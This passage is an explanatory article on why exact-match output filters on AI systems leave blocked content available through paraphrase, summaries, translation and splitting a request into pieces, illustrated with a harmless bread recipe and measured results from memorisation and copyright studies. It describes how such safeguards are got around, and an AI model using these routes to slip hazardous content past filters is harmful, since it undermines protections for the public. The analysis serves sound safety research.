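# Whether filters that block exact hazardous text leave the information available in paraphrase

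## What an output filter checks, and what it means for information to remain

An output filter checks an AI system's answers before or while the user receives them. It can block an answer, cut it off partway or replace it. Developers use output filters to keep chatbots and coding assistants from giving users copyrighted text, private data, abusive content, and biological or chemical information that could help someone build a weapon.

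An exact-match filter blocks text that contains a string from a stored list. Many different sentences can convey the same information, so the filter can block every exact copy of a passage and still leave its content available in a paraphrase (a rewording in the same language), a summary or a translation. A meaning-based classifier is a trained model that scores text for hazardous content, whatever its wording.

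Exact matching is used mostly for copyright and code, and for simple screening against word lists. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, offered a setting that blocked suggestions matching public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put the overlap that triggered it at roughly 150 characters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses meaning-based filters for biology and chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these filters, whose training examples include paraphrases and translations, so the weakness of exact matching does not describe Anthropic's safeguards. Exact matching is still worth examining because an exact-match filter can do its stated job perfectly. When it does, information gets past it only because the same information can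 be worded differently, not because the filter was poorly engineered.

### Where the filter sits

The model behind a chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The developer can intervene at several points. An input filter examines the user's request and, if it flags the request, keeps it from reaching the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because the developer has trained it to decline requests of that sort, and the refusal is then the model's answer. The output filter comes last. It is separate from the model and checks whatever the model has written, including answers that the refusal training failed to prevent.

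Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, sort such measures by whether the developer changes the model or the system around it. An output filter is part of the surrounding system, so the model still contains the same information. The filter also has to hold some version of what it blocks, since a list of forbidden strings is a copy of the forbidden text and a classifier has learned from examples of it. Even if a developer kept the information out of the model, it would still be elsewhere in the system. The filter isn't included with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, so someone who downloads the model has no output filter unless they build their own.

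Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a compact definition that covers filters on requests and on answers alike. Let P be the set of strings that the developer permits. For a string x, the filter returns

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer". All the difficulty sits in P. The developer can define it by wording, which Glukhov and colleagues call a syntactic constraint (their example is a ban on slurs from a given set), or by meaning, a semantic constraint (no instructions for illegal activities). A wording rule is easy to verify, since a program need only look for the pattern. A meaning rule calls for interpretation, and interpretation can go wrong. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, a text can satisfy every rule about wording and still have content that the developer meant to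 forbid.

In practice, filters often have to judge unfinished answers. Anthropic's output classifier estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues paired it with a classifier for requests, partly because an answer may make no sense without the question. For example, a reader who hasn't seen the question can't tell that "Yes, for 35 minutes" is a baking instruction.

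### One recipe in several versions

A bread recipe is harmless, but like a laboratory procedure, it gives operations in a fixed order, with quantities, times and a temperature. Suppose a developer wanted to keep the following recipe from users and added its text to an exact-match filter's blocklist.

1. Mix 500 g of strong white flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 5 g of instant yeast until no dry flour remains.
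2. Cover the bowl and rest the dough for 30 minutes.
3. Knead the dough for 10 minutes.
4. Let it rise for 90 minutes.
5. Shape it into a round loaf and leave it to prove for 45 minutes.
6. Bake at 230 °C for 35 minutes.

The recipe has six steps and ten numbers: four weights, five times and an oven temperature. Here is a paraphrase:

"Stir half a kilo of bread flour together with 350 ml of water, ten grams of salt and five of fast-acting yeast until all the flour is wet. Leave this under a cloth for half an hour, work it by hand for ten minutes, then give it an hour and a half to rise. Form a ball, wait three quarters of an hour, put it in an oven heated to 230 degrees, and take it out after thirty-five minutes."

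The paraphrase keeps all six steps in the right order and all ten numbers, though most of the numbers are now in words or in other units. The longest run of words it shares with the original is "of salt and", which no sensible blocklist would contain.

A summary might read, "Make a plain yeast dough, rest it, knead it, let it rise, shape it and let it rise again, then bake it in a hot oven." This keeps the six steps in order but drops every number. An experienced baker could supply the numbers from habit, but a beginner would have to guess them.

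In German, the last step reads "Das Brot 35 Minuten bei 230 °C backen." The translation keeps the operation, the time and the temperature, but almost nothing in it matches the English except the figures. It conveys only that step, and the other five would need translating too.

### Three claims about what is gone

When a developer announces that a filter has "removed" the recipe, the word could stand for any of three claims:

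1. The listed string does not appear in the answer.
2. The answer does not convey the content.
3. No user can get the content from the system, by any series of requests.

An exact-match filter establishes only that the output doesn't contain the blocked text. A paraphrase can pass the filter and still convey the same information. Ippolito and colleagues observed this in real models, though their study concerned privacy and copyright rather than hazards. They built a filter that kept a model from producing any word sequence on a list drawn from its training data. The models instead produced close variants, with small changes in spelling, punctuation or word choice, that a human reader would consider nearly the same text.

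The second claim can be true of every answer while the third is false. One user might ask how much water goes with 500 g of flour, then in separate conversations how long a dough should rise and how hot an oven should be for a round loaf. The answers together can make up the recipe, even though no single answer does. Glukhov and colleagues describe the general case by writing a forbidden text w as S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a piece that the filter permits and S is the structure that joins the pieces. A filter that checks each answer alone cannot detect S.

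Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this argument holds only if the user knows the structure. Any chatbot will print the letters of the alphabet, which can spell out any secret, but only someone who already has the secret can put them in the right order. Someone who asks how long a kneaded dough should rise knows at least that bread involves kneading and rising. How much forbidden content a user can assemble from permitted pieces therefore depends on how much of S the user already knows or can get from the system. In the bread example, the summary is the structure, and a filter tuned to exact quantities would let it through.

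These claims also differ in how they can be checked. The first can be settled by comparing one text with one list. The second requires a judgement about a text and its reader. The third covers every conversation that anyone could have with the system, so testers can refute it by finding a way through, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Even if the third claim were true, the content could remain in the model's parameters and in cookbooks.

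A match also does not show that information has escaped. "Knead the dough for 10 minutes" could appear in many recipes for pizza or rolls. If the list includes that sentence as a separate entry, the filter will block those recipes too. A harmless exchange that the filter blocks is a false positive.

How much the first claim's weakness matters depends on what the filter is for. Bogen and colleagues explain that American copyright law protects a work's original expression but leaves its facts and ideas free. A cookbook publisher that wants to keep its paragraphs out of a chatbot's answers therefore gets much of what it wants from exact matching, but not all, because a court can also find infringement where the expression is substantially similar. A developer who wants to withhold the method is trying to block what copyright leaves anyone free to restate.

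### The reader's share

Whether an answer conveys anything depends on who reads it. Suppose a novice knows only that bread bakes somewhere between 150 and 250 °C and considers the eleven multiples of ten in that range equally likely. Reading the figure 230 narrows the novice's eleven candidates to one. A baker who uses 230 every morning learns nothing from it. A novice who doesn't know German learns little from the German line until someone translates it.

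Bogen and colleagues raise two cases from chemistry that depend on this point. In one, the user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source but can't follow it, and the model explains the parts they don't understand. In the other, the user has everything except one detail, innocuous in itself, and the model supplies it. Both cases depend on what the user already has and understands, but an output filter checks only the text. The filter's designer therefore has to make an assumption about the reader, and that assumption determines what counts as conveying the content.

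### Hazardous information, dual use and uplift

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its basic term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Falsehoods can also do harm, but he sets them aside. Hazardous information is therefore true information that could help someone cause serious harm.

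Bostrom separates data hazards, where specific data such as a blueprint is dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. In the recipe, the ten numbers are the data and the summary is close to the bare idea. Without the numbers, most technical procedures are nearly useless to most readers. But Bostrom observes that the idea alone may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires", and that sometimes just showing that something is possible helps others to repeat it. A summary without the figures is therefore safe only if the reader can't supply them.

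Bostrom also names the attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to potent information that is already public. Clumsy suppression can create this risk, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom was writing about secrecy and censorship in general, but the point seems to apply to a filter that visibly stops an answer mid-sentence.

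In biology, it is hard to separate hazardous information from harmless information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, stress how much of the field is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Knowledge of a dangerous pathogen can help people develop countermeasures or use disease as a weapon. They conclude that there is no clear boundary around a set of biological information with only harmful uses that could be blacklisted, which is a problem for any filter that starts from a list of what to block.

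In one of their cases, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 that existing antitoxins seemed not to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. This also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first appeared.

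Lewis and colleagues also say that the hazard depends on who might misuse the information. A rogue state may be able to act on something that is useless to a lone terrorist without money, equipment or practical skill. Publishing an easily discovered fact adds little risk when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they already have it or will soon find it. The risk may be greater when they are many and unskilled, since a good number of them would never find the fact alone. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the most hazardous piece to disclose is the one that is hardest to discover.

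This way of thinking leads to the idea of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do with other available sources. Lewis and colleagues include this comparison in their test for high-risk information, which must add significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. Sharma and colleagues are concerned mainly with uplift to non-experts, and they argue that it becomes significant only if the system is reliable, since a non-expert can't check the science, helps with the vast majority of questions that come up along the way, and gives detailed, specific answers. For someone new to baking bread, the paraphrase is detailed enough to meet the last condition, but the summary is not. If every bag of flour already has the recipe printed on it, though, even the original text gives the beginner no uplift.

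## How exact-match filters work and what they let through

The simplest exact-match filter searches the model's finished answer for anything on its list and, if it finds a match, discards the answer and runs the model again. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring and point out two faults. A model that has memorised a passage, meaning it can reproduce that stretch of its training text, may be so likely to write it that every new attempt fails too, and the user gets no answer. And if the filter looks only for whole passages, an answer that copies half of one and then diverges will pass.

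The filter they built instead, MemFree (short for "memorisation-free decoding"), works during decoding, when the system picks each next token. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens.

### Checking one token at a time

MemFree works as follows:

1. The developer cuts the protected text into overlapping n-grams and stores them.
2. At each point in an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoding procedure proposes one.
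3. The filter joins the proposed token to the n − 1 tokens before it and looks up the resulting n-gram.
4. If the n-gram is in the store, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the procedure picks again from the rest.
5. If not, the token joins the answer and the process moves on to the next one.

Suppose the filter stores the bread recipe as runs of five words. The model has written "Knead the dough for", and its most probable next word is "10". The filter blocks "10" because "Knead the dough for 10" is a stored run. The next most probable word may well be "ten", which gives "Knead the dough for ten minutes". It could also be "12", in which case the filter has slightly changed the recipe. Either way, the answer contains no stored run of five words.

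### Storing the list

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text corpus of about 800 GB. Searching the full corpus at every token would be impractical, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all 0 at the start, with a few hash functions. Each hash function maps a string to a position in the row, and the same string always gets the same position. To store an n-gram, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the bits at those positions. If any bit is still 0, the program never stored that n-gram. If they are all 1, the filter reports a match.

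Suppose a filter has a row of 20 bits and three hash functions. Storing "knead the dough for" sets bits 3, 8 and 15 to 1, and storing "rest the dough for" sets bits 2, 8 and 19. If a lookup of "feed the cat for" checks bits 2, 3 and 15, the filter finds three 1s and reports a match, although nobody stored that phrase. The filter never misses a stored phrase, because no operation turns a 1 back into a 0.

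The developer chooses how often false matches occur by choosing the length of the row. For N stored items and a false-match rate p, the number of bits m and the number of hash functions k are

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)², k = (m / N) ln 2,

both rounded up. At a rate of 1%, this comes to about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions, which is what Ippolito and colleagues used. They saved more space by leaving out n-grams that don't recur in the corpus, because models mostly memorise repeated text. Their filter of repeated 10-grams took up 1.6 GB, and a filter of all 10-grams would have taken 40.5 GB. By the formula, that is room for about 1.3 billion and 34 billion n-grams. Ten thousand look-ups took about 50 milliseconds on a single processor core.

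A Bloom filter contains no readable text, so as a blocklist it reveals less than a plain copy of the forbidden passages. But anyone who obtains it can still test guesses against it.

### Choosing n

If n is too small, the filter blocks common phrases. With n = 3, it would block "the dough for", which probably appears in many bread recipes. If n is too large, the filter misses short copies. The third step of the recipe has six words, so a filter with n = 7 would let through an exact copy of that step on its own.

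Ippolito and colleagues chose to block matches of ten tokens, a length they considered cautious. The filter stops the model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". To estimate how much the filter would restrict ordinary writing, they checked how many reference answers in standard language tests a filtered model could not reproduce word for word. In a set of summaries of American bills, 88.6% of the references contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often from the name of a statute. The effect is smaller than this figure suggests, because only 3% of all the 10-grams in those summaries were blocked and each match changes only one token of the answer. Some matches can also be accidental. At a false-match rate of 1%, a 200-token text has about an 85% chance of setting off the filter by accident at least once.

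Users writing in other languages could lose more text to the filter. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English, so it splits foreign words into many tokens, and ten tokens may cover only a few words. In a Russian test set, the filter matched 42.9% of the 10-grams.

A ten-token match is also weak evidence of copying, because some ten-token endings are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data, and about 24% as often for comparable passages written after its training, which it can't have memorised.

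### What the filter left

For the main test, Ippolito and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 strings from the Pile and let it write 50 more. Without a filter, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With MemFree it reproduced four. In this experiment the filter stored only n-grams that occurred at least ten times in the corpus, and those four continuations occurred less often than that.

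To find out how close the filtered answers still came to the originals, they used BLEU, a score devised for judging machine translation. BLEU counts the n-grams that an answer shares with a reference text. Let p₁ be the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where b is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. An identical text scores 1.

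Compared with the recipe's third step, "Knead the dough for ten minutes" matches on 5/6 of its single words, 3/5 of its two-word runs, 2/4 of its three-word runs and 1/3 of its four-word runs, giving a BLEU score of 0.54. "Knead the dough for 90 minutes" also scores 0.54, though it would ruin the bread. "Work it by hand for ten minutes", from the paraphrase in the previous section, shares no two-word run with the original and scores 0. BLEU can identify a near-copy, but it doesn't measure whether the new wording keeps the content.

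Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75. They chose this threshold by reading examples, and set it high so that their count would be a lower bound. If someone changes every tenth word of a long text, the four shares are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the score is 0.74, just below the threshold. Such a text could pass a 10-gram filter and still look like a copy to a reader.

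With MemFree running, the average score stayed at about 0.6 for all the model sizes they tried. We can't tell from an average how many individual answers were near-copies, but most answers needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass the filter. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the answer noticeably more similar to the original. They also repeated an earlier study of memorisation without a filter, and found that counting near-copies along with exact ones as much as doubled the total. In that worst case, an exact-match filter would have let half of the memorised text through unchanged.

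The models produced near-copies from prompts that contained only the opening of a passage and didn't ask for a disguised version. When the filter removes a token, the model's other probabilities stay as they were, and the most likely remaining token is often a variant of the one removed, such as "&" for "and". The text so far is still almost the same as the memorised passage, so the model's next predictions return to it. Copilot also produced near-copies from ordinary prompts with its matching filter on. Deliberately restyled prompts got memorised code past the filter as well, but the ordinary prompts matter more here because they show that the leak doesn't depend on a hostile user.

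### Later measurements

Those experiments date from 2022, and the models in the MemFree tests are tiny by present standards. More recent work has measured the gap between exact and near-exact copying in larger models, though without a filter in place. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and compared the next 50 with the original. They counted a near-copy if the output differed from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. When the model always chose its most probable token, it copied 0.61% of the passages exactly, or 1.62% with near-copies included. When they instead counted every passage that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing, the figures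 were 1.42% for exact copies and at least 2.57% with near-copies included. The rates were close to zero for passages written after the model's training, so predictable text can't account for much of the copying.

The gap was wider for a famous novel. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, could reproduce 4,324 passages of *The Great Gatsby* exactly or nearly. Of these, 1,606 met the one-in-a-thousand standard only when near-copies counted, and for 1,289 of those the model had no chance of producing the exact text. For the 7-billion-parameter version, counting near-copies added only 76 passages. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and a filter that ignored spacing and punctuation would catch some of these near-copies.

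Even these newer figures measure wording, so a paraphrase that changed every phrase would not count as a copy. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) observes that research on memorisation has begun to move away from matching strings, for much the same reason.

### How many wordings a list would need

A developer would struggle to list every paraphrase of the recipe. If each of its six sentences has ten acceptable wordings, and any wording of one step can go with any wording of the others, there are 10⁶, or one million, versions with the same quantities and times in the same order. A list of complete recipes would need a million entries to block them all, and a model could get past the filter by producing just one version that the developer had left out.

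Storing sentences instead of whole recipes cuts the list to sixty entries. But this works only if the model writes one step per sentence. The paraphrase in the previous section put resting, kneading and rising into a single sentence, which would match none of the sixty. The developer could store shorter fragments to catch it, but the filter would then also block other people's pizza recipes.

Ten wordings is also a low estimate. With four verbs, three ways of referring to the dough, five ways of giving the time and two word orders, the kneading step alone has 120. Six steps with that many wordings each would give about three trillion recipes. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built a tool that let annotators record the correct translations of a sentence in compact form, and found that ordinary sentences have billions of them, all rewordings of one another.

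To block paraphrases with an exact-match filter, somebody has to list in advance every sentence that means the same as "Knead the dough for 10 minutes", as well as every way of splitting it up or merging it with neighbouring sentences. Producing this list is harder than storing it, since a Bloom filter with a 1% false-match rate could hold a billion wordings of one sentence in about 1.2 GB. A program that could produce the list reliably could also judge the answers directly, so the developer would no longer need a list.

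An exact-match filter has far fewer variants to block when the string itself is the secret. People write a phone number in only a handful of ways, so a list could include them all. Genetic sequences also look like plain strings, but they have many equivalent forms.

### What copyright asks of a filter

Exact matching remains in use because some developers want to control wording. Copilot's filter is still available as a setting. According to GitHub's documentation, it compares each suggestion and the surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index is at most a few months old and excludes private code and code hosted elsewhere. The filter also withholds near matches, although GitHub notes that not every Copilot product supports blocking. Matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions.

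GitHub's *Preview* (2022) conceded that blocking didn't suit every use and announced an alternative that would show programmers where similar code appears and under which licence. This is a sensible remedy for copyright, since a programmer who knows the source can credit it or comply with the licence, but it would not suit a dangerous laboratory procedure.

The same difference in aims shows up in BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, designed to remove long quotations from a model's answers. After the model finishes its answer, a Bloom filter of 25-character strings finds passages that match a protected corpus, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation reaches a set limit, such as 50 characters, the system tells a second model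 to rewrite the answer without those words. It then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If quotations remain after a fixed number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer. With that option on, it guarantees that no quotation over the limit gets out.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B they had further trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. They gave the model the start of each article and let it continue. They also ran MemFree, giving a newer test of the 2022 method. Another model graded each continuation on a five-point scale for how much of the original article's information it contained. They separately asked questions about facts in the articles and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones.

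| | Answers with a quotation over 50 characters | Over 100 characters | Information from the original (out of 5) | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62.5% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 47.9% |
| MemFree | 33.4% | 0.7% | 2.0 | 45.0% |
| BloomScrub, without refusals | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.1 | 47.8% |

BloomScrub removed most of the quotations and left the information almost unchanged. The scores need careful interpretation because the unfiltered model conveyed little of the original articles, so there was little information to lose, and short factual answers probably contained few quotations to rewrite. Still, keeping the facts was a design goal. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so Zhang and colleagues criticize methods that make a model forget a text because it may forget the facts too. They also acknowledge that paraphrased copying remains an open problem even for copyright.

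A filter for hazardous content would have to lower the values in the last two columns of the table. If a developer ran BloomScrub on the bread recipe, the second model's task would be to write something like the paraphrase in the previous section, with all ten numbers intact, so the method would still be available. The developer could drop the rewriting step and have the system refuse at the first match, but BloomScrub would then be an ordinary exact-match filter, and the model's own rewordings would pass it.

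## What paraphrase, summary and translation preserve, and how to measure it

An answer that passes an exact-match filter may give the user the whole recipe, a rough outline of it or a version with a mistake in it, depending largely on how the model has changed the wording.

### Three ways of rewording

A careful paraphrase keeps the facts, their order and the quantities. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In the rephrased problem the ducks "produce" the eggs and breakfast becomes a "morning meal", but all four numbers stay the same and Janet still earns $18 a day. The new version omits the detail that she sells fresh duck eggs, which does not change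 the answer.

A paraphrase can go wrong where the writer converts a quantity or replaces a technical term. The bread paraphrase could safely turn 350 g of water into 350 ml, because a millilitre of water weighs a gram. But a cup of flour weighs roughly 120 to 150 g, depending on how tightly the baker packs it, so "four cups of flour" could mean anything from 480 to 600 g. With the same amount of water, the dough could turn out sticky or stiff.

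A summary leaves things out on purpose. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, measured how much eight models from 2024 and 2025 left out when they summarised 445 long contracts. GPT-4.1 broke each contract down into separate facts and questions, and labelled each one as a main point or a supporting detail. The summaries conveyed only 6% to 20% of all facts and answered 9% to 28% of all questions. But summaries from seven of the eight models answered at least 60% of the main questions on average. GPT-4.1 also marked the summaries, so anything it tends to overlook affects these figures.

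In Bostrom's terms, a summary will usually keep an idea hazard, because the general idea is a main point, and lose a data hazard, because the specifics are details. But sometimes the specifics are the main point. If an article's main finding is that a certain loaf bakes best at 230 °C, any decent summary will include that temperature.

A translation keeps nearly everything for anyone who can translate it back, which free software can do. A full German version of the recipe would have all six steps and all ten numbers. Errors can arise where languages or countries have different conventions. A German recipe that asks only for *Hefe* (yeast) may mean fresh yeast, and a baker needs about three times as much fresh yeast as instant. In German, 7.5 g is written "7,5 g", and a program that dropped the comma would turn it into 75 g.

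### Errors that a novice can't see

An experienced baker would notice that 75 g of instant yeast is too much for a half-kilo loaf. A beginner doesn't know the normal amount, and the sentence with the mistake reads as smoothly as the others. Sharma and colleagues assume that non-experts in science also miss such mistakes, but don't measure this. In their red-teaming programme, in which people tried to defeat the safeguards, they told participants which of their answers had scored well enough. They note that an ordinary user would not get this help.

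Small error rates add up over a long procedure. The recipe has six steps and ten numbers, or sixteen facts in all. If each fact has a 98% chance of surviving a rewording, independently of the others, all sixteen survive 72% of the time. At 95%, that falls to 44%. Not every mistake would spoil the bread, so the reworded recipe would work more often than this.

A beginner who asks for the recipe twice may notice that one answer lists 5 g of yeast and the other 50 g. The beginner then knows there is a mistake but not which answer contains it, though a third answer would often show which. Rewording errors therefore protect less against a user who asks repeatedly than against one who reads a single answer. An error in the model's underlying information protects better, because all three answers may repeat it.

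### Test questions in other words

One way to test whether a rewording keeps the original's content is to see what a person or a model can learn from it. Yang and colleagues did this with language models. Developers want to keep benchmark questions out of a model's training data, because a model trained on the questions will get a misleadingly high score. They usually search the data for n-grams it shares with the benchmark, which is exact matching applied to training text instead of a model's answers.

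Yang and colleagues rephrased the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and trained Llama 2 models on the new versions. They then tested the models on the original questions.

| What they trained Llama 2 13B on | Score on the original questions |
|---|---|
| No test questions | 54.8% |
| The original questions | 100% |
| English rewordings | 85.9% |
| Chinese translations | 80.9% |

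They tried a 10-gram check on three of the subjects, and it found none of the rephrased or translated questions. For the English rewordings, this is partly because they selected ones that string matching would miss. The Chinese result is more striking because the model learned from Chinese text and then answered an exam in English, without anyone translating the questions back.

Training on rewordings of the GSM-8K arithmetic problems raised the same model's score from 28.7% to 95.3%. Translation between programming languages preserved less of the useful information. The code-writing model CodeLlama 13B improved from 36.0% to 81.1% on a set of Python problems after training on reworded Python, but only to 48.2% after training on versions in C.

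These models went through the questions sixteen times, so a person who read a rewording once would learn less. The gap between 85.9% and 100% also doesn't prove that the rewordings lost information, because the model may have failed to connect some of them with the originals.

Unlike the Yang experiment, in which the questions were reworded deliberately, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) is about rewordings that got into training data by accident. The researchers searched about 260 GB of text used to train Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates of test questions, which include paraphrases and any other problem that teaches a model to solve the test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces,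 a programming competition site.

They then ran the developers' standard clean-up methods on the duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%. A language model had identified the duplicates. Compared with human labels, it rarely labelled a false pair as a duplicate but missed many true ones, so the real number of duplicates is probably higher.

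Their training experiments give more mixed evidence on how much content the duplicates carry. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, training on synthetic duplicates raised scores by about 20 percentage points, as much as training on exact copies. But scores rose equally on questions whose duplicates the model had never seen, which suggests that the model learned how to handle that kind of question rather than the particular answers. On MBPP, exact copies raised scores on the copied exercises by 17 points, while semantic duplicates raised them by only 2. A text can therefore match another in meaning, by this broad definition, and still teach a model little about the specific case.

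Developers still use n-grams for this job, and some acknowledge the limits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, describes a scan that compared the training data with benchmark questions in runs of eight tokens. It notes that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

### Retold stories

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter that stops a model from copying sentences also stops it from copying a story. The paper quotes an American court's 1930 warning that if copyright covered only the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

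To measure literal copying, the researchers gave models the first 200 words of passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the next 50 words the models wrote with the original. To measure the copying of content, they had GPT-4 list about twenty key events for each of 118 novels, using study-guide summaries. They then gave the models the opening of a story based on one of these events and asked them to continue it with an original story. A smaller language model checked which events from the book appeared in the result, and a program searched for the characters' names. A story counted as copied if it passed a set threshold for events or for characters. The models also answered short factual questions about the books.

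Chen and colleagues ran these tests with and without MemFree, the exact-match filter described in the previous section. These are the results for Llama 3 70B:

| | Passages copied almost exactly | Stories that copied events | Stories that copied characters | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |

The filter stopped nearly all the literal copying but left the other measures unchanged. Human annotators disagreed with about a third of the events that the automatic check reported. But the check made the same kinds of mistake with and without the filter, so its errors probably don't explain why the number of copied stories didn't drop. The factual score is weaker evidence because the correct answers averaged 2.6 words, which leaves almost nothing for a filter of long n-grams to catch.

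A newer model can look safer when only wording is measured, even though it copies more content. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced fewer passages than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%), but it more often copied events (3.4% against 1.5%) and characters (4.5% against 1.4%).

Several members of the same group later tried changing the model itself. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, collected passages that a model had memorised, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book passages that the model reproduced closely fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 64.0% to 61.2%. MMLU doesn't test knowledge of those books, so the scores show that the model kept its general knowledge, but not how much of the books' content it kept.

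In a second version of the method, which gives more direct evidence, Chen and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, a chat model, to copy only when an instruction allowed it. Asked for famous passages from books and poems, the model recalled 10.5% of them when copying was forbidden and 27.5% when it was allowed. The second figure was almost the same as before the training. The model had learned to avoid the original wording but could still produce it.

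Paraphrase also makes leaks harder to detect. *ISACL* (2025) trained a detector to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to reproduce copyrighted text. The detector was less accurate on retold stories than on literal copies, although the data included fewer retold stories.

### Questions that a summary can still answer

A good summary may share few phrases with its source, and BLEU and similar scores penalise it for that, so researchers who study automatic summaries have long needed a measure of content. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a method that answers the same questions from the summary and from the source, then compares the answers. If they differ, the summary has probably changed a fact.

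Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use questions in both directions. To measure coverage, a language model writes questions about the source and tries to answer them from the summary alone, with instructions not to fill gaps from its own knowledge:

coverage = (questions the summary can answer) / (all questions)

To measure consistency, the model writes questions about the summary, looks up the answers in the source and checks whether they agree with the summary. In tests on seven collections of human-rated summaries, the coverage score's best agreement with the human ranking was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

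The bread recipe shows why both checks are necessary. Suppose someone writes sixteen questions, one for each step and one for each number. The paraphrase answers all sixteen, for a coverage of 1, and the summary answers six, for a coverage of 0.375. A faulty paraphrase that gives the kneading time as 90 minutes still answers the question about kneading time, so its coverage is also 1, and only the consistency check catches the error.

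The results of question-based evaluation depend on good questions and a system capable of answering them, according to the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025). Choosing the questions is especially difficult for hazardous text. Nguyen and colleagues tell their model to write six to twelve questions about key information and to avoid trivial details, but in a technical procedure, a detail that seems trivial may be the one the reader lacks.

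A score designed to reward good summaries can even rank texts in the wrong order for a filter's purposes. Fahimi and colleagues argue that a text with every detail is closer to a paraphrase than a summary, so their Fact Preservation Score gives credit for main facts and subtracts it for supporting ones:

score = (share of main facts kept) × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

If the six steps are the main facts and the ten numbers are supporting facts, the bread summary scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The paraphrase scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, although a beginner could bake only from the paraphrase. Someone testing a filter would do better to count all the facts that remain, both main and supporting.

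The right list of questions also depends on the reader. One measure in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) gives a language model a description of a reader's job, field and needs, and has it list what a good summary should tell that person. A second step marks each item as covered if the summary addresses it, "even if phrased differently". For the bread recipe, a professional baker's list might contain only the proportions of flour, water, salt and yeast, while a beginner would need all sixteen facts and perhaps an explanation of kneading.

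### Scoring by rubric

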